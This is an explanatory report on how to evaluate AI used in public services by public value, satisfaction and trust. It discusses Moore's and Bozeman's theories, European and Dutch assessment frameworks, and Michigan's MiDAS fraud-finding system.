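# Evaluating AI in public services by public value, citizen satisfaction and trust

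## What is public value, and why are cost and speed not enough?

Governments use artificial intelligence to answer citizens' questions, sort applications, flag suspicious claims and tax returns, and help their own staff search and write. The United States federal government listed 3,611 such uses across 56 agencies in its 2025 inventory, up from 1,757 a year earlier (Ramos, 2026, *Governments Are Counting AI Tools. They Should Be Measuring Public Value*). Evaluating these systems means finding out whether they do any good, and for whom. Evaluations usually start with efficiency metrics, which measure cost, time or volume per unit of work, such as minutes saved per case, cases closed per week or money recovered per investigator.

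Researchers in public administration have developed broader criteria than cost and speed. Public value is what a public body produces that the public, acting collectively, has reason to want, and it includes outcomes, fairness and legitimacy as well as services. Citizen satisfaction is a person's own rating of a public service, which agencies usually collect by survey. Trust is a person's willingness to rely on an institution or system, while trustworthiness is whether it deserves that reliance. These can easily diverge, since someone can be satisfied with an office that treats a neighbour unjustly, or trust a system that makes many mistakes. Public value is the broadest of these criteria, and it came out of an older argument about how to run a government.

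### New Public Management

New Public Management was a wave of reforms that brought the methods of private firms into government. Ministries sold assets, contracted out services, gave citizens vouchers and told agencies to become more businesslike. According to Entsminger (2022), in *Public Sector Artificial Intelligence Strategies*, this approach became dominant in American and European administration in the 1990s. Its economic premise was that markets create value and that the state's job is to support them and step in where they fail. By that reasoning, a good agency delivers a specified service at the lowest cost, and efficiency is the natural test of any new technology.

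Entsminger argues that administrators who work this way will use AI for the same ends. For example, software that automates document handling, with a person checking its work, carries little technical risk, but the agency still has to decide what to do with the time it gains. It can change how it deals with the public, cut staff, or hand the operation to a contractor, and the number of hours saved is the same in all three cases.

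Two American scholars, Mark Moore and Barry Bozeman, offered the best-known alternatives. Calling them both critics of New Public Management slightly oversimplifies their positions. Roberts, reviewing Bozeman's 2007 book, counted Moore among the movement's central thinkers. This view has some merit because Moore, like others in the movement, wrote for managers and compared them with their counterparts in business.

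### Moore's public value and the strategic triangle

In *Creating Public Value* (1995), Moore proposed that public managers exist to create public value just as private managers exist to create private value. The two kinds of value differ in who judges them. In a 2024 teaching note, also titled *Creating Public Value*, Moore, Moore and colleagues point out that a customer who spends her own money is the judge of what a firm sells her. People who receive a public service seldom pay its full cost. Taxpayers do, and they attach conditions, but they can express what they want only through what Moore and colleagues call "imperfect democratic political processes". A public agency with satisfied clients may therefore still be failing the people who pay for it.

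Another difference, which matters a good deal for AI, is that the state uses authority as well as money. A benefits office pays people, but it also demands documents from them, fines them and takes their tax refunds. It is better to judge a fine by whether the state had grounds for it and gave the person a hearing than by whether the person was a satisfied customer.

Moore and colleagues sort public value into four cells by dividing both welfare and justice into individual and collective forms. Individual welfare covers needs met and wants satisfied, while collective welfare covers conditions such as a prosperous economy and safe surroundings. Individual justice means that the state protects a person's rights and dignity and imposes duties fairly, and collective justice means that it does so equally across groups. Ordinary commercial value falls only under individual welfare. For a system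 that detects fraud, much of what is at stake is justice, which efficiency metrics don't measure.

Moore's strategic triangle is a way to test a plan. Moore and Khagram, who trace it to Moore's 1995 book, describe it as questions about three things: the public value an organisation wants to produce, the sources of legitimacy and support that will authorise and fund it, and the operational capabilities that will deliver it. The capabilities must be able to produce the intended value, that value must attract support, and the support must be enough to cover the costs and risks of using those capabilities.

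Suppose a city wants a chatbot to answer questions about public housing. Its engineers can build one that works, so the operational corner looks sound. But the chatbot lacks legitimacy if tenants and councillors will not accept its answers about who qualifies. And if people wait two years because the city has too few flats, quicker answers will produce little public value, however well the software performs. Testing only the software would not reveal either problem.

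The triangle is limited as a measuring instrument because it has no units or weights. In the article *Creating Public Value*, Moore describes it as a tool for spotting opportunities and planning, which managers can adapt to monitor progress. He took up measurement in a later book, *Recognizing Public Value* (2013), which ANZSOG, the Australia and New Zealand School of Government, characterises as a philosophy of qualitative assessment. The four-cell matrix is also limited. Moore and colleagues concede that it does not generate a list of the values at stake in a given case, so somebody has to find out what conditions people live in and what they need.

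### Bozeman's public values and public value failure

Bozeman started from society instead of the manager. Public values, in the plural, are principles such as fairness and transparency that people agree government should uphold. Under his 2007 definition, which Nabatchi (2011) quotes in *Exploring the Public Values Universe*, public values provide a normative consensus about the rights and benefits citizens should have, the obligations they owe to society and one another, and the principles on which governments and policies should rest.

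Bozeman built on this to define public value failure, a counterpart to market failure. It occurs when neither government nor market upholds a value that the public holds. Economists say a market fails when it allocates resources inefficiently, and they treat this as a reason for government to act. Bozeman objected that a market can be perfectly efficient and still conflict with a society's values. His extended example is the sale of human kidneys. A market might match buyers and sellers smoothly, and many people would still think it wrong.

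His 2002 article gave seven conditions that signal such a failure:

- People have lost the means of voicing their values and combining them into a public decision.
- Private suppliers operate where the public interest calls for a government monopoly (an "imperfect monopoly").
- A few people hoard benefits that ought to reach everyone.
- Too few providers exist for something the public values.
- Decision-makers look only at the short term.
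- Decision-makers treat an irreplaceable resource as though money could substitute for it.
- Market transactions threaten people's basic subsistence.

Bozeman and Johnson (2014) proposed two more in *The Political Economy of Public Values*, and researchers have since tested the idea of public value failure in an experiment with citizens. Entsminger, following Bozeman, distinguishes a public value failure from the violation of a public value. An official who leaks a medical file violates the value of privacy, whereas a public value failure is a failure in the means a society has for securing privacy at all.

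Bozeman and Johnson call Moore's theory and Bozeman's "quite different". Moore treats public value as something like profit, which an organisation can make more or less of, while Bozeman treats public values as a set of principles, closer to the articles of a constitution. An evaluator who follows Moore asks whether, all things considered, a programme made people better off and treated them justly, and whether the public authorised it. Following Bozeman, the evaluator asks which agreed principles the programme touches and whether any institution protects them. The difference matters when a system saves a lot of money but denies some people a hearing. Moore's approach lets a manager weigh the savings against the denial, although the justice row means that the denial must be counted. Under Bozeman's approach, the denial is still a breach however much the system saves.

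Each approach has a weakness. Moore leaves a great deal to unelected managers, and Bozeman depends on a consensus that may not exist. Entsminger reproduces a classification of fifteen values in European countries' AI strategies and finds consensus on only three: freedom, responsibility, and justice and fairness. Privacy, equality, transparency and even the rule of law are classed as contested. An agency that wants to evaluate its system against agreed public values will therefore have only a short and very general list to use.

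### Outputs, outcomes and impacts

Whichever theory evaluators prefer, they still have to decide whether to measure outputs, outcomes or impacts. An output is what a service delivers, an outcome is the change that follows for its users, and an impact is the lasting effect on them and on society. Moore and colleagues illustrate the difference with a school system. Lessons, tests, free meals and careers advice are outputs, but the public wants schools to produce capable and resilient adults who can build a life and contribute to their communities. Moore and colleagues write that outputs are easy to observe and worth tracking, but have public value only insofar as they affect the quality of life.

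For an unemployment agency, the outputs are decisions, measured by how many claims it approves or refuses and how quickly. An outcome is that a person who lost her job received the money she was entitled to before her rent was due. The impacts include an avoided eviction and, over years, whether working people believe the insurance will be there when they need it. AI tends to affect outputs first, because most of it is meant to produce decisions faster. Whether outcomes and impacts also change is a separate empirical question.

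Model benchmarks, impact assessments and impact evaluations are easy to confuse but serve different purposes. A model benchmark tests an AI model on a fixed set of tasks with known answers, such as how often it classifies a sample of old claims correctly. It can be run before any citizen has encountered the system. An impact assessment is a review of likely effects, normally before deployment, in which officials set out whom the system could harm and how they would prevent that harm. *Governing with AI*, by Régis, Martin-Bariteau and colleagues, recommends that public institutions carry out an algorithmic impact assessment before deploying any AI tool and publish the result. An impact evaluation measures the effects that a system in use has caused. It needs a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the system, because waiting times and error rates also change for other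 reasons.

The names are easy to confuse, particularly "impact assessment" and "impact evaluation". A favourable impact assessment is a forecast, so an agency that has one and a good benchmark score still has no evidence of how the system affected people.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, an agency receives 100,000 benefit claims in a year, and 1% of them are fraudulent. It installs a screening system that catches 80% of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 2% of the honest ones.

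| | Fraudulent claims | Honest claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 1,980 | 2,780 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 97,020 | 97,220 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

The system finds 800 frauds and flags 1,980 honest people, so fewer than 29% of the people it flags have done anything wrong. Honest claimants outnumber fraudulent ones by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many errors. If *p* is the share of claims that are fraudulent, *s* the share of frauds caught and *f* the share of honest claims wrongly flagged, then the proportion of flags that are right is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*). If fraud were at 10% instead of 1%, the same system, with the same error rates, would be right about 82% of the people it flags. An agency therefore cannot decide how to treat a flagged person from a benchmark score alone; it also needs to know how common fraud is among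 the people it screens.

Nor does overall accuracy help. The system classifies 97.8% of claims correctly. A rule that flagged nobody would score 99%.

The manager's dashboard shows two figures, fraud found and hours saved. If the agency investigates each flag before counting it, the fraud figure is 800. If it counts every flag, the figure is 2,780, and each honest person wrongly flagged makes the system look better. If the agency also recovers $3,000 on each flagged claim, it collects $8.34 million, including $5.94 million from people who did nothing wrong.

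The hours tile has a similar defect. Suppose clerks used to spend 15 minutes checking each claim, or 25,000 hours a year. If they now check only the flagged claims, they spend 695 hours and save 24,305. If they stop checking those as well, the agency saves the full 25,000, but the extra 695 hours come from removing the one step that could have cleared the 1,980 honest claimants.

The consequences of a flag matter at least as much as the number of flags. The 1,980 mistakes are a nuisance if each prompts a polite phone call but much more serious if each stops a family's income for four months, and neither tile would show a change from one to the other. The tiles also leave out how the old arrangement performed, so nobody can tell whether the software wrongly flags fewer people. That comparison could favour the system. If clerks working by hand used to flag 3% of honest claims, they wrongly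 suspected 2,970 people a year, 990 more than the software does.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Something close to the bad version of this example happened in Michigan. In October 2013, the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency began replacing a 30-year-old mainframe with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS. According to Charette's *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*, the aims were to pay only those who deserved benefits, respond to claims faster, and cut more than 400 jobs, about a third of the staff. By the agency's measures, the project went very well. It came in on time and under budget, and the number of people suspected of fraud rose fivefold. The agency charged a penalty of 400% of the disputed sum, the highest in the country, and the money it collected raised its funds from about $3 million to more than $69 million in a little over a year.

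The part of MiDAS that decided fraud cases used fixed rules, though people often describe the system as AI, as Régis and colleagues do. Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a summary of a federal appeal, describes logic trees that processed cases without staff. They produced a finding of fraud if a claimant failed to return a fact-finding questionnaire or gave certain multiple-choice answers. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency also introduced errors by averaging the wages that employers reported each quarter. Somebody who worked in January, lost the job and claimed in March could appear to have been earning while on benefits. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributed 72% of the reversals in one batch of cases to its handling of quarterly wages.

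Grant Bauserman's case, which the Michigan Supreme Court set out in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), shows that a case counted as detected fraud could involve no fraud. Bauserman had collected benefits from September 2013 to March 2014. In December 2014 the agency told him that he had been ineligible and had misled it, and that he owed $19,910. He protested in time through the agency's website, but in June 2015 the agency intercepted his tax refund. In September, almost ten months after accusing him, it looked at the information he had sent, concluded that he had been eligible and had concealed nothing, declared its earlier findings "null and void", and later gave the money back.

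Many other people were in his position. The primary source is *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), a statement from the agency's parent body, the Michigan Talent Investment Agency. Officials reviewed 62,784 cases in which the agency had imposed a fraud penalty and the claimant had not appealed. The computer alone had decided 40,195 of them, and the reviewers reversed 85% of these. In the other 22,589, an investigator had taken part after the computer started the process, and the reviewers reversed 44%. In total, they reversed about 44,000 cases, or 70%. Some people had more than one case, and the agency later estimated that about 40,000 people were wrongly accused, according to Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023). The often-quoted 93% error rate comes from an earlier review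 of only some of the cases.

Two details in the 2017 statement complicate the usual account. Most of the people whose fraud findings the reviewers reversed had received money to which they were not entitled, though without intending fraud. The agency was therefore often right that it had overpaid but wrong that the claimant had committed fraud, and a 400% penalty depended on that distinction. The 44% figure also shows that putting a person in the process is not enough. Investigators made a large difference if the two groups of cases were comparable, which they may not have been, but they still upheld thousands of accusations that were later reversed.

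There were signs of trouble outside the headline numbers. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) describes a graph in the state's audit showing that the backlog of appeals grew to more than 26,000 cases in April 2015. The agency ended computer-only fraud decisions in August 2015, but it would have had reason to stop earlier if it had watched appeals and their results as closely as it watched fraud findings. The best-known European parallel is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which tax officials wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters.

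Redress took much longer than the accusation. The state began refunding $20.8 million in 2017. Bauserman and others had sued in 2015, but a 2019 ruling on deadlines limited their class to people from whom the agency first took money on or after 9 March 2015 (State of Michigan, 2022). In July 2022, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the plaintiffs could seek damages for a breach of their constitutional right to due process, because no other adequate remedy existed. The parties settled for $20 million that October, and the Court of Claims gave final approval on 29 January 2024, according to the State of Michigan's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). About 3,000 people shared the money, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (2024). That is fewer than one in ten of those the agency had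 wrongly accused. In a separate federal case, the agency's supervisors won in 2023 because the plaintiffs had not shown that the procedures broke clearly established law.

In Moore's terms, the agency had ample operational capacity but lost its legitimacy, and the value it produced in the justice row was plainly negative. Bozeman's terms are harder to apply. Taking property without a hearing violated a public value, but whether Michigan also saw a public value failure depends on how one judges a remedy that came nearly nine years after the first seizures in the class and that most of the accused could not use.

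### Efficiency is a public value too

Efficiency still matters because delays hurt people and waste uses up money that could have gone to someone else. Nabatchi lists it among the values that public administration has always served, alongside others with which it often conflicts.

Ramos gives the example of Wisconsin, whose licensing department used AI to shorten the wait for the occupational licences that nurses, contractors and cosmetologists need before they can legally start work. The department issued 35% more licences in 2023 and 2024 than in any earlier two-year period, and the additional wages are estimated at $54 million. This before-and-after comparison doesn't show how much of the rise came from AI and how much from more applicants or other reforms. Whatever AI's share, speed is a fairly good measure here of what a nurse wants from the state, because a three-week delay means three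 weeks without pay.

Slow services also add to administrative burden, the learning, paperwork and stress that a person bears to obtain a public service. People have to find out that a benefit exists, assemble documents, wait on the phone and worry about making a mistake, and agencies rarely record any of this. Ramos cites an estimate that eligible Americans forgo more than $140 billion in federal benefits each year, partly because the process is too hard. AI could reduce this burden, but it can also shift work from the agency to the applicant. An agency that replaces a clerk's ten-minute interview with an hour-long online form lowers its cost per case but takes more of the applicant's time. MiDAS shifted work in an extreme form by treating an unreturned questionnaire as proof of fraud.

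Michigan's later history is the strongest evidence that caution can also do harm. When the pandemic put huge numbers of people out of work, the same system became an obstacle to those who needed money at once. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan changed unemployment rules. Now 648,000 may have to repay benefits* (2021) found that the system routinely flagged parents who could not work because their children were at home, and that claimants could often clear such a flag only by phoning an overwhelmed agency. State auditors criticised the agency for the opposite fault, estimating that it had paid $10.2 billion to people who were ineligible or potentially ineligible, a figure that Bridge Michigan also reported. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency replied in *Audit of unemployment claims processing ignores context, reforms* (2023) that lawmakers of both parties had urged it to rush money out.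 Within a decade, the agency had accused honest people, delayed payments to people in need, and paid billions that it could not justify. A single measure of speed or of fraud found would have revealed at most one of these failures at a time.

Régis and colleagues argue that governments should not wait until they have removed every risk from AI, because the public sector would fall further behind private firms in adopting technology, which would weaken already fragile public confidence in government institutions. But they say a government must first state what value a project should create and choose indicators that can show over time whether it has done so.

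A better efficiency metric would also solve part of the problem by itself. An agency that measures cost per decision will always look more efficient when it decides faster. If it measures cost per correct decision and includes appeals, refunds and compensation, errors count against it. Michigan's refunds and settlement come to $40.8 million, compared with a fund that had grown by roughly $66 million. The years of litigation and the staff time for reviewing 62,784 cases would add to that cost. The total would still leave out the harm to some of the accused, who Charette says went bankrupt or lost their homes.

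## What frameworks have researchers proposed for AI in public services?

Cost per correct decision would have served Michigan better than the figures it used, but it is still a single measure of cost. To measure what it leaves out, researchers usually work in three steps. They divide public value into dimensions, such as better services or greater trust, then choose an indicator for each dimension that an evaluator can observe and count, and then name a data source for each indicator. Most frameworks for AI define the dimensions well but give little detail on indicators and data sources. They take most of their dimensions from research on e-government, the effort since the 1990s to put forms, payments and records online.

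### The e-government models

An early list came from the British Cabinet Office. Talbot recounts in *The value of everything* (2006) that its Strategy Unit took up Moore's ideas in about 2001, held workshops and seminars, and published a paper in 2002 that it revised two years later. Kelly, Mulgan and Muers (2002) gave this discussion paper the same title as Moore's book, *Creating Public Value*, and it carried a notice on the front that it did not represent the government's views. British officials have remained interested in public value, and more than twenty years later the civil service's policy designers commissioned Kattel and Gronchi (2025), in *Public Design Evidence Review*, to re-examine the concept's origins and how to measure it.

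Kelly, Mulgan and Muers sorted what citizens value into services, outcomes and trust. Because they count trust separately, an office that runs good services and gets good results can still destroy value by losing the confidence of the people it serves. They also hold that something is of value only if citizens are willing to give something up for it, such as money, time, personal information or some freedom. This test suits AI fairly well, since a system that tailors a service to each person generally needs more data about that person. A claimant who would like a faster decision, but would not hand over her bank records to get one, places a fairly low value on speed.

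The list that AI researchers have borrowed most directly is a later one. Twizeyimana and Andersson (2019) reviewed the research on e-government and found six kinds of value that it was supposed to yield:

- improved public services
- improved administrative efficiency
- more open government
- more ethical and professional conduct by officials
- more trust and confidence in government
- improved social value and well-being

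They then condensed the six into three dimensions: improved public services, improved administration and improved social value. Trust, which was one of three headings in 2002, is no longer a separate heading.

Twizeyimana and Andersson acknowledge that the dimensions overlap in both their list of six and their list of three. This makes it a problem to add up the scores. Suppose a new online form reduces the number of applications that fail because a document is missing. Applicants get a better service, clerks spend less time writing letters, and more poor families receive money. An evaluator who scores all three dimensions and adds the scores together would count one change three times.

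Researchers have tested some e-government models with surveys. Bagul, Chaudhary and Mahajan (2026), in *Determinants of Public Value in Digital Governance*, questioned 439 users of digital services in India. In their model, features of a service, such as efficiency and openness, affect the public value that users perceive, which in turn affects their intention to use such services. The links were statistically significant, and the model accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in its outcome (R² = 0.68). This is weaker support than it sounds, because the same people rated both the services and their own intention to use them, and someone who likes a website will probably call it efficient, valuable and worth using again. The respondents were also a convenience sample of mostly urban, educated people who were already online. Older, rural and less educated Indians are the people a digital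 service is most likely to lose, but the results do not extend to them, as Bagul and colleagues acknowledge.

Their paper also shows how loosely researchers cite one another's lists. It credits Twizeyimana and Andersson with five dimensions (service quality, efficiency, transparency, trust and citizen satisfaction), but the original list has six, and satisfaction is not among them.

### The European Commission's AI Watch framework

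*Artificial Intelligence in public services* (Misuraca and van Noordt, 2020) classifies 230 uses of AI by European governments according to their purpose. It was the first study of public services for AI Watch, the European Commission's service for monitoring AI in Europe. Of the 230 uses, 157 (68%) aimed to improve performance, meaning faster or cheaper work. Another 49 aimed at inclusion, for example by making a service easier for people who struggled with the old version, and 24 aimed at more open government. The percentages are only a rough guide because the sample was not random and most cases came from the Netherlands, Portugal, Denmark and Estonia.

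Misuraca and van Noordt found little evidence of how AI in public services had affected the public. Many claims about its effects rested only on technical tests of algorithms in controlled settings. Their own case studies suggested two ways a technically sound system could fail to help. Officials who do not trust the software may recheck all of its work, which takes longer than before. A system may also get better at detecting social problems that the agency has neither the money nor the political approval to act on.

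In September 2020, van Noordt and Misuraca (2020) presented a conference paper, *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence technologies in public services: towards an assessment framework*. The AI Watch study describes their approach in detail. The evaluator first records the type of AI, the level of government and the policy area, because these influence how deep any change goes. The evaluator then considers four conditions that help or hinder adoption: digital infrastructure, the organisation's resources, the maturity of the country's digital government, and the maturity of its digital society. In this framework, adopting AI makes organisational change possible, which leads to improved administration, public services and social value.

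These three results are the same as Twizeyimana and Andersson's dimensions. Misuraca and van Noordt added a fourth box for unintended or negative effects. It matters more than its place in the diagram suggests, because every dimension in the older list begins with the word "improved", and an evaluator who fills in only those has nowhere to record that a system made something worse.

They also proposed four sources for the requirements that a system should meet: the values in the European Union's treaties and its Charter of Fundamental Rights, the norms of good administration, the promises in a government's AI strategy, and negative requirements, which are things a system must not do. The negative requirements are the closest the framework comes to a pass mark. One example is an upper limit on false positives, but that limit needs a more precise definition. The hypothetical fraud screen in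 the previous section wrongly flagged 2% of honest claimants, which would pass a 5% limit, but 71% of the people it flagged were honest. An agency could therefore meet or miss its limit depending on which percentage it used.

Misuraca and van Noordt define the impact of AI as the public value perceived by agencies, businesses and citizens, but the data collection they planned starts with officials. Public sector representatives would answer a questionnaire about their experience of adopting AI, and managers would reconstruct what had helped or hindered it. The researchers would check the questionnaire using at least 30 completed copies, and they considered interviewing a comparison group that had adopted other digital technology but no AI. Experts and representatives of interested groups would then discuss scenarios in workshops. Citizens contribute mainly through their stated preferences,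 which help to forecast effects that have not happened yet. One reason may be that, as the researchers mention in a footnote, people who use a public service can seldom tell what part AI played in it.

The approach is meant for use both before and after deployment, so that evaluators can compare the results. Nobody had tried it as of 2020, but Misuraca and van Noordt planned at least ten case studies to test and revise it. Thirty questionnaires are enough to reveal badly worded questions but too few to validate a statistical model with so many parts.

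### Dutch work on impact assessment

Four researchers at TNO, a Dutch applied research organisation, helped to develop the AI Watch method. Two of them, van Veenstra and Timan, later published their own framework in *A Public Value Impact Assessment Framework for Digital Governance* (2022). It applies to digital government in general, with AI as one of several technologies. They argue that evaluators need indicators tailored to the case because the impacts of a public system are broad and sometimes conflict. The analysis covers the policy behind a service, the organisation that runs it and the technology.

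Van Veenstra and Timan applied their framework to three real services, some for businesses and some for citizens. They used action research, in which researchers take part in the work they are studying. This gives them access to people and documents that an outsider would not see, and it is a reasonable way to find out whether officials can use a framework. But it is a poor test of whether the framework gives the right answer, because the people who designed it also apply it and judge the result. Tailored indicators fit an agency's own service, but the agency cannot use them to compare that service with others.

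Bagheri and Dirksen (2025), in *Toward developing a Social Impact Assessment for AI in the public sector*, argue that existing assessment methods tend to work from the top down, concentrating on technical and ethical concerns and overlooking wider effects on society. They want an assessment that reflects the priorities of different groups of citizens, especially vulnerable ones. So far they have compared existing methods and identified what a new one should take into account. They have not yet built the framework, which they call SIA4AI, so it has no fixed dimensions and has not been tried on a real system.

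A related Dutch instrument, the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment from 2021, has been used more in practice. *Responsible AI Innovation in the Public Sector* recommends how to run such an assessment, drawing on fifteen that its authors facilitated in Dutch public bodies that were developing, buying or deploying AI. Most frameworks in this literature have had far fewer field trials. However, these trials provide evidence about the assessment process, and it remains unclear whether the systems treated people any better afterwards.

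Two instruments rely even more on conversation. Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Toolkit* (2026) is for organisations without a large technical team. Staff talk to the people a system is most likely to affect, ideally while the project is still an idea that can be changed or dropped. *Impact Matters!* (2026) presents an audit called Impact-AI, in which the auditor interviews a project's members about how they govern it, what model and data they use, and what social, environmental and economic impacts it has. The auditor also asks for the project's theory of change, which is an account of how an intervention is expected to produce its effects, including its assumptions and risks. The interviews are then converted into ratings using a catalogue of criteria. Unlike the toolkit, Impact-AI gets its evidence from the people who run a project, who can explain how they think it works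 but are badly placed to notice users who give up partway through.

### From value to data: a benefits chatbot

Misuraca and van Noordt planned to use a 2018 model by Faulkner and Kaufman to help choose their case studies. Faulkner and Kaufman had reviewed earlier attempts to measure public value and reduced them to four components: outcome achievement, trust and legitimacy, service delivery quality, and efficiency. Apart from efficiency, these are close to the Cabinet Office list of 2002. The list is also short enough to use for following one case from start to finish.

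Suppose a benefits agency puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about housing support. The agency might fill in the model as follows.

| Component | What the public wants here | Indicator | Data source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome achievement | People who are entitled to housing support receive it | Share of entitled people who asked the chatbot and were receiving support 60 days later | Chat logs linked to payment records; caseworkers' checks on a random sample of people who did not apply |
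| Trust and legitimacy | People regard the agency and its answers as fair and open | Share who say the agency treated them fairly and told them how to challenge an answer | Survey of a random sample of users, including those told they do not qualify |
| Service delivery quality | Anyone can get a usable answer | Share who could act on the answer without contacting the agency again, by language and disability | Records of repeat contacts; a short user survey; trials with screen readers |
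| Efficiency | The benefits justify the cost | Full cost per entitled person who receives support, including the applicant's own time | Agency accounts; staff time records; users' estimates of time spent |

The first row is the hardest to fill in. In one month, 10,000 people ask the chatbot whether they qualify, and it tells 4,000 of them that they probably do not. These people never apply, so the agency has no record of refusing them. Caseworkers therefore contact a random 200 of the 4,000, review their circumstances, and find that 30 were entitled. That is 15%, or about 600 of the 4,000 if the sample is typical. The margin of error is about five percentage points either way, so the real number is probably between 400 and 800.

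The agency might never learn of those people from the other rows. People who do not know the answer was wrong may still rate a quick, polite reply highly. If the agency measured efficiency in staff hours, it would count the mistakes as savings, since a person who does not apply creates no work. Faulkner and Kaufman's definitions make such errors easier to miss, because they define three of the four components largely by what people perceive: whether the public trusts an organisation, how users experience a service, and whether its benefits seem to outweigh its costs. A chatbot that sounds confident could do well on all three even when its answers are wrong.

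Each indicator in the example also has drawbacks. To link chats to payments, the agency has to identify users, and some people would ask more freely if they were anonymous. Checking 200 people takes caseworkers away from claims. The 15% is also hard to interpret without a comparison. If telephone staff told a group of callers that they probably did not qualify, and 20% of them were in fact entitled, the chatbot's negative answers would be more reliable, provided that similar people use both services. To get the telephone figure, the agency would have to run the same check on callers.

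The model does not determine any of the entries in the table. A department worried about overpayment could have written "nobody receives support by mistake" in the first row. It would then have used a different indicator and different data, and might have reached the opposite conclusion about the same chatbot.

### What reviews of the field have found

Reviewers of this literature repeatedly point out the lack of evidence. *Public Value-Driven Assessment of Trustworthy AI in the Public Sector* (2024) concludes that research on assessing AI by public value is "still in its infancy". It singles out citizen engagement as a gap, along with the lack of a critical view of human-centred AI more generally. It calls for in-depth empirical studies to make the ethical and social parts of the frameworks measurable.

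Published research on AI in general public administration was also mostly theoretical as of 2021. Madan and Ashok (2023), in *AI adoption and diffusion in public administration*, reviewed 73 publications from searches they ran that year. Of these, 58% were conceptual papers or literature reviews, 29% were qualitative studies, and only seven (10%) were quantitative. The review excluded policing and healthcare, where measurement may well be further along, but the frameworks described above are for general administration.

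The problem predates the interest in AI. Fischer, Heuberger and Heine reviewed research on digital government as a whole and found that plans and intentions were well documented, but the actual impact was still largely unknown. Panagiotopoulos, Klievink and Cordella (2019) write in *Public value creation in digital government* that digital projects must now show that they create public value, although it is unclear what public value means in this setting or how technology helps to create it. If they are right about this gap in the theory, more data would not be enough, because two evaluators could measure different things and both report them as public value.

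Some researchers have studied value as citizens perceive it. Wang, Teo and Janssen (2021) used Moore's theory to examine how this perceived value relates to the use of AI, a relationship they called poorly understood. But such studies measure perceived value, and the 600 people in the chatbot example would not have perceived anything wrong.

### Coding public values across the literature

A newer way to organise the field is to code every paper against a fixed list of values. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) did this with 91 highly cited papers from 2019 to 2025 in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*. They took five values from a framework for good digital governance by Stalenhoef and colleagues (2024) and interpreted each as AI researchers most often do.

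| Value | Usual interpretation for AI | Example of an indicator in the codebook |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Transparency: the public can inspect the logic of decisions | Whether citizens can contest or appeal automated decisions |
| Procedural justice | Explainability: officials can give reasons to those affected | Whether means of redress are available |
| Human rights | Non-discrimination: the system does not reproduce past inequality | Whether profiling erodes people's autonomy |
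| Quality of governance | Implementation capacity: the state can deploy and manage the system | Whether services are effective and efficient |
| Responsibility | Accountability: an identifiable public body answers for the decision | Whether outsiders can audit and verify outputs |

Most of these are principles in Bozeman's sense, whereas Faulkner and Kaufman's components are closer to Moore's idea of value that an agency produces. There is no separate row for a service's effects on people. The 600 entitled people who went away would probably come under effectiveness, one of several sub-values of quality of governance, alongside agility and security.

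Rystrøm and colleagues coded each paper by breaking it into its main claims. A language model drafted the list of claims, and a human coder then read the whole paper, corrected the list and made every judgement. For each claim, the coder recorded which values it concerned and which of five types of system it was about. Hand-coded systems, such as MiDAS, follow rules that people wrote. Glass-box and black-box systems both learn their rules from data, but experts can read the rules only in glass-box systems. General-purpose systems, such as large language models, are already trained for many tasks, usually by an outside company. Agentic systems carry out a series of actions on their own.

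The types matter because each needs a different indicator for the same value, such as the duty to explain a decision. If the benefits chatbot follows a script, an auditor can find the line that produced a wrong answer. If it runs on a large language model, it can give a fluent explanation that may have little to do with how it arrived at the answer, so the auditor has to test many replies instead. Rystrøm and colleagues cite New York City's MyCity chatbot, which the city launched without enough testing on local rules. It wrongly told employers that they could take a cut of their workers' tips.

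In 50 of the 91 papers (55%), the coders could not tell which type of system the researchers had studied. They found that 31% of the papers used one type of system to justify the work but studied another, and that 41% drew conclusions broader than their evidence supported. Claims about the quality of governance, which includes efficiency and effectiveness, were the most likely to go beyond the evidence. None of the papers empirically studied an agentic system, though selecting highly cited papers favors older research. These figures are probably too low, because second coders could withdraw criticisms but not add them.

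An agency looking for an indicator in this literature therefore often cannot tell whether researchers developed it on a system like its own. Of the 91 papers, 33 were literature reviews or conceptual papers, and 21 were vignette experiments, in which participants react to a description of an imaginary system. Only 22 were case studies.

### Too many values, too little testing

The lists can be criticized for being too long, for having overlapping items and for having hardly ever been validated. The first two criticisms apply to the codebook by Rystrøm and colleagues, which has more than two dozen sub-values under its five values. The ability to challenge a decision is an indicator of participation and also appears under procedural justice, where it is called disputability. Non-discrimination belongs to human rights and is also an indicator of procedural justice. This overlap does little harm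 when sorting papers, because coders may assign a claim to several values at once. In a scorecard, it would give discrimination double weight without anyone having decided that it should.

The literature contains little validation of any kind. One kind is agreement, meaning that two evaluators who apply the same framework to the same system should reach similar results. Rystrøm and colleagues could not double-code enough papers to estimate how often their coders agreed, and coding text is easier than judging a working agency. Another kind is prediction, meaning that systems a framework rates as low-risk should harm fewer people than systems it rates badly. Testing this would require following many assessed systems for years. The survey by Bagul and colleagues offers only the weakest kind, evidence that people's answers relate to one another as the model specifies.

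Defenders of the frameworks can reply that they are mainly meant to inform deliberation, not to produce scores. Madan and Ashok describe two schools of thought about public value. The institutional school draws up typologies of values. The generative school holds that value depends on the context and emerges partly from the deliberation itself. On the generative view, a long and overlapping list is a decent agenda for a meeting, because discussing discrimination twice does no harm and missing it entirely would do a lot. Data & Society's toolkit fits this view. The facilitated Dutch assessments are easy to defend on the same grounds, because they lead to a better-informed decision about whether and how to go ahead.

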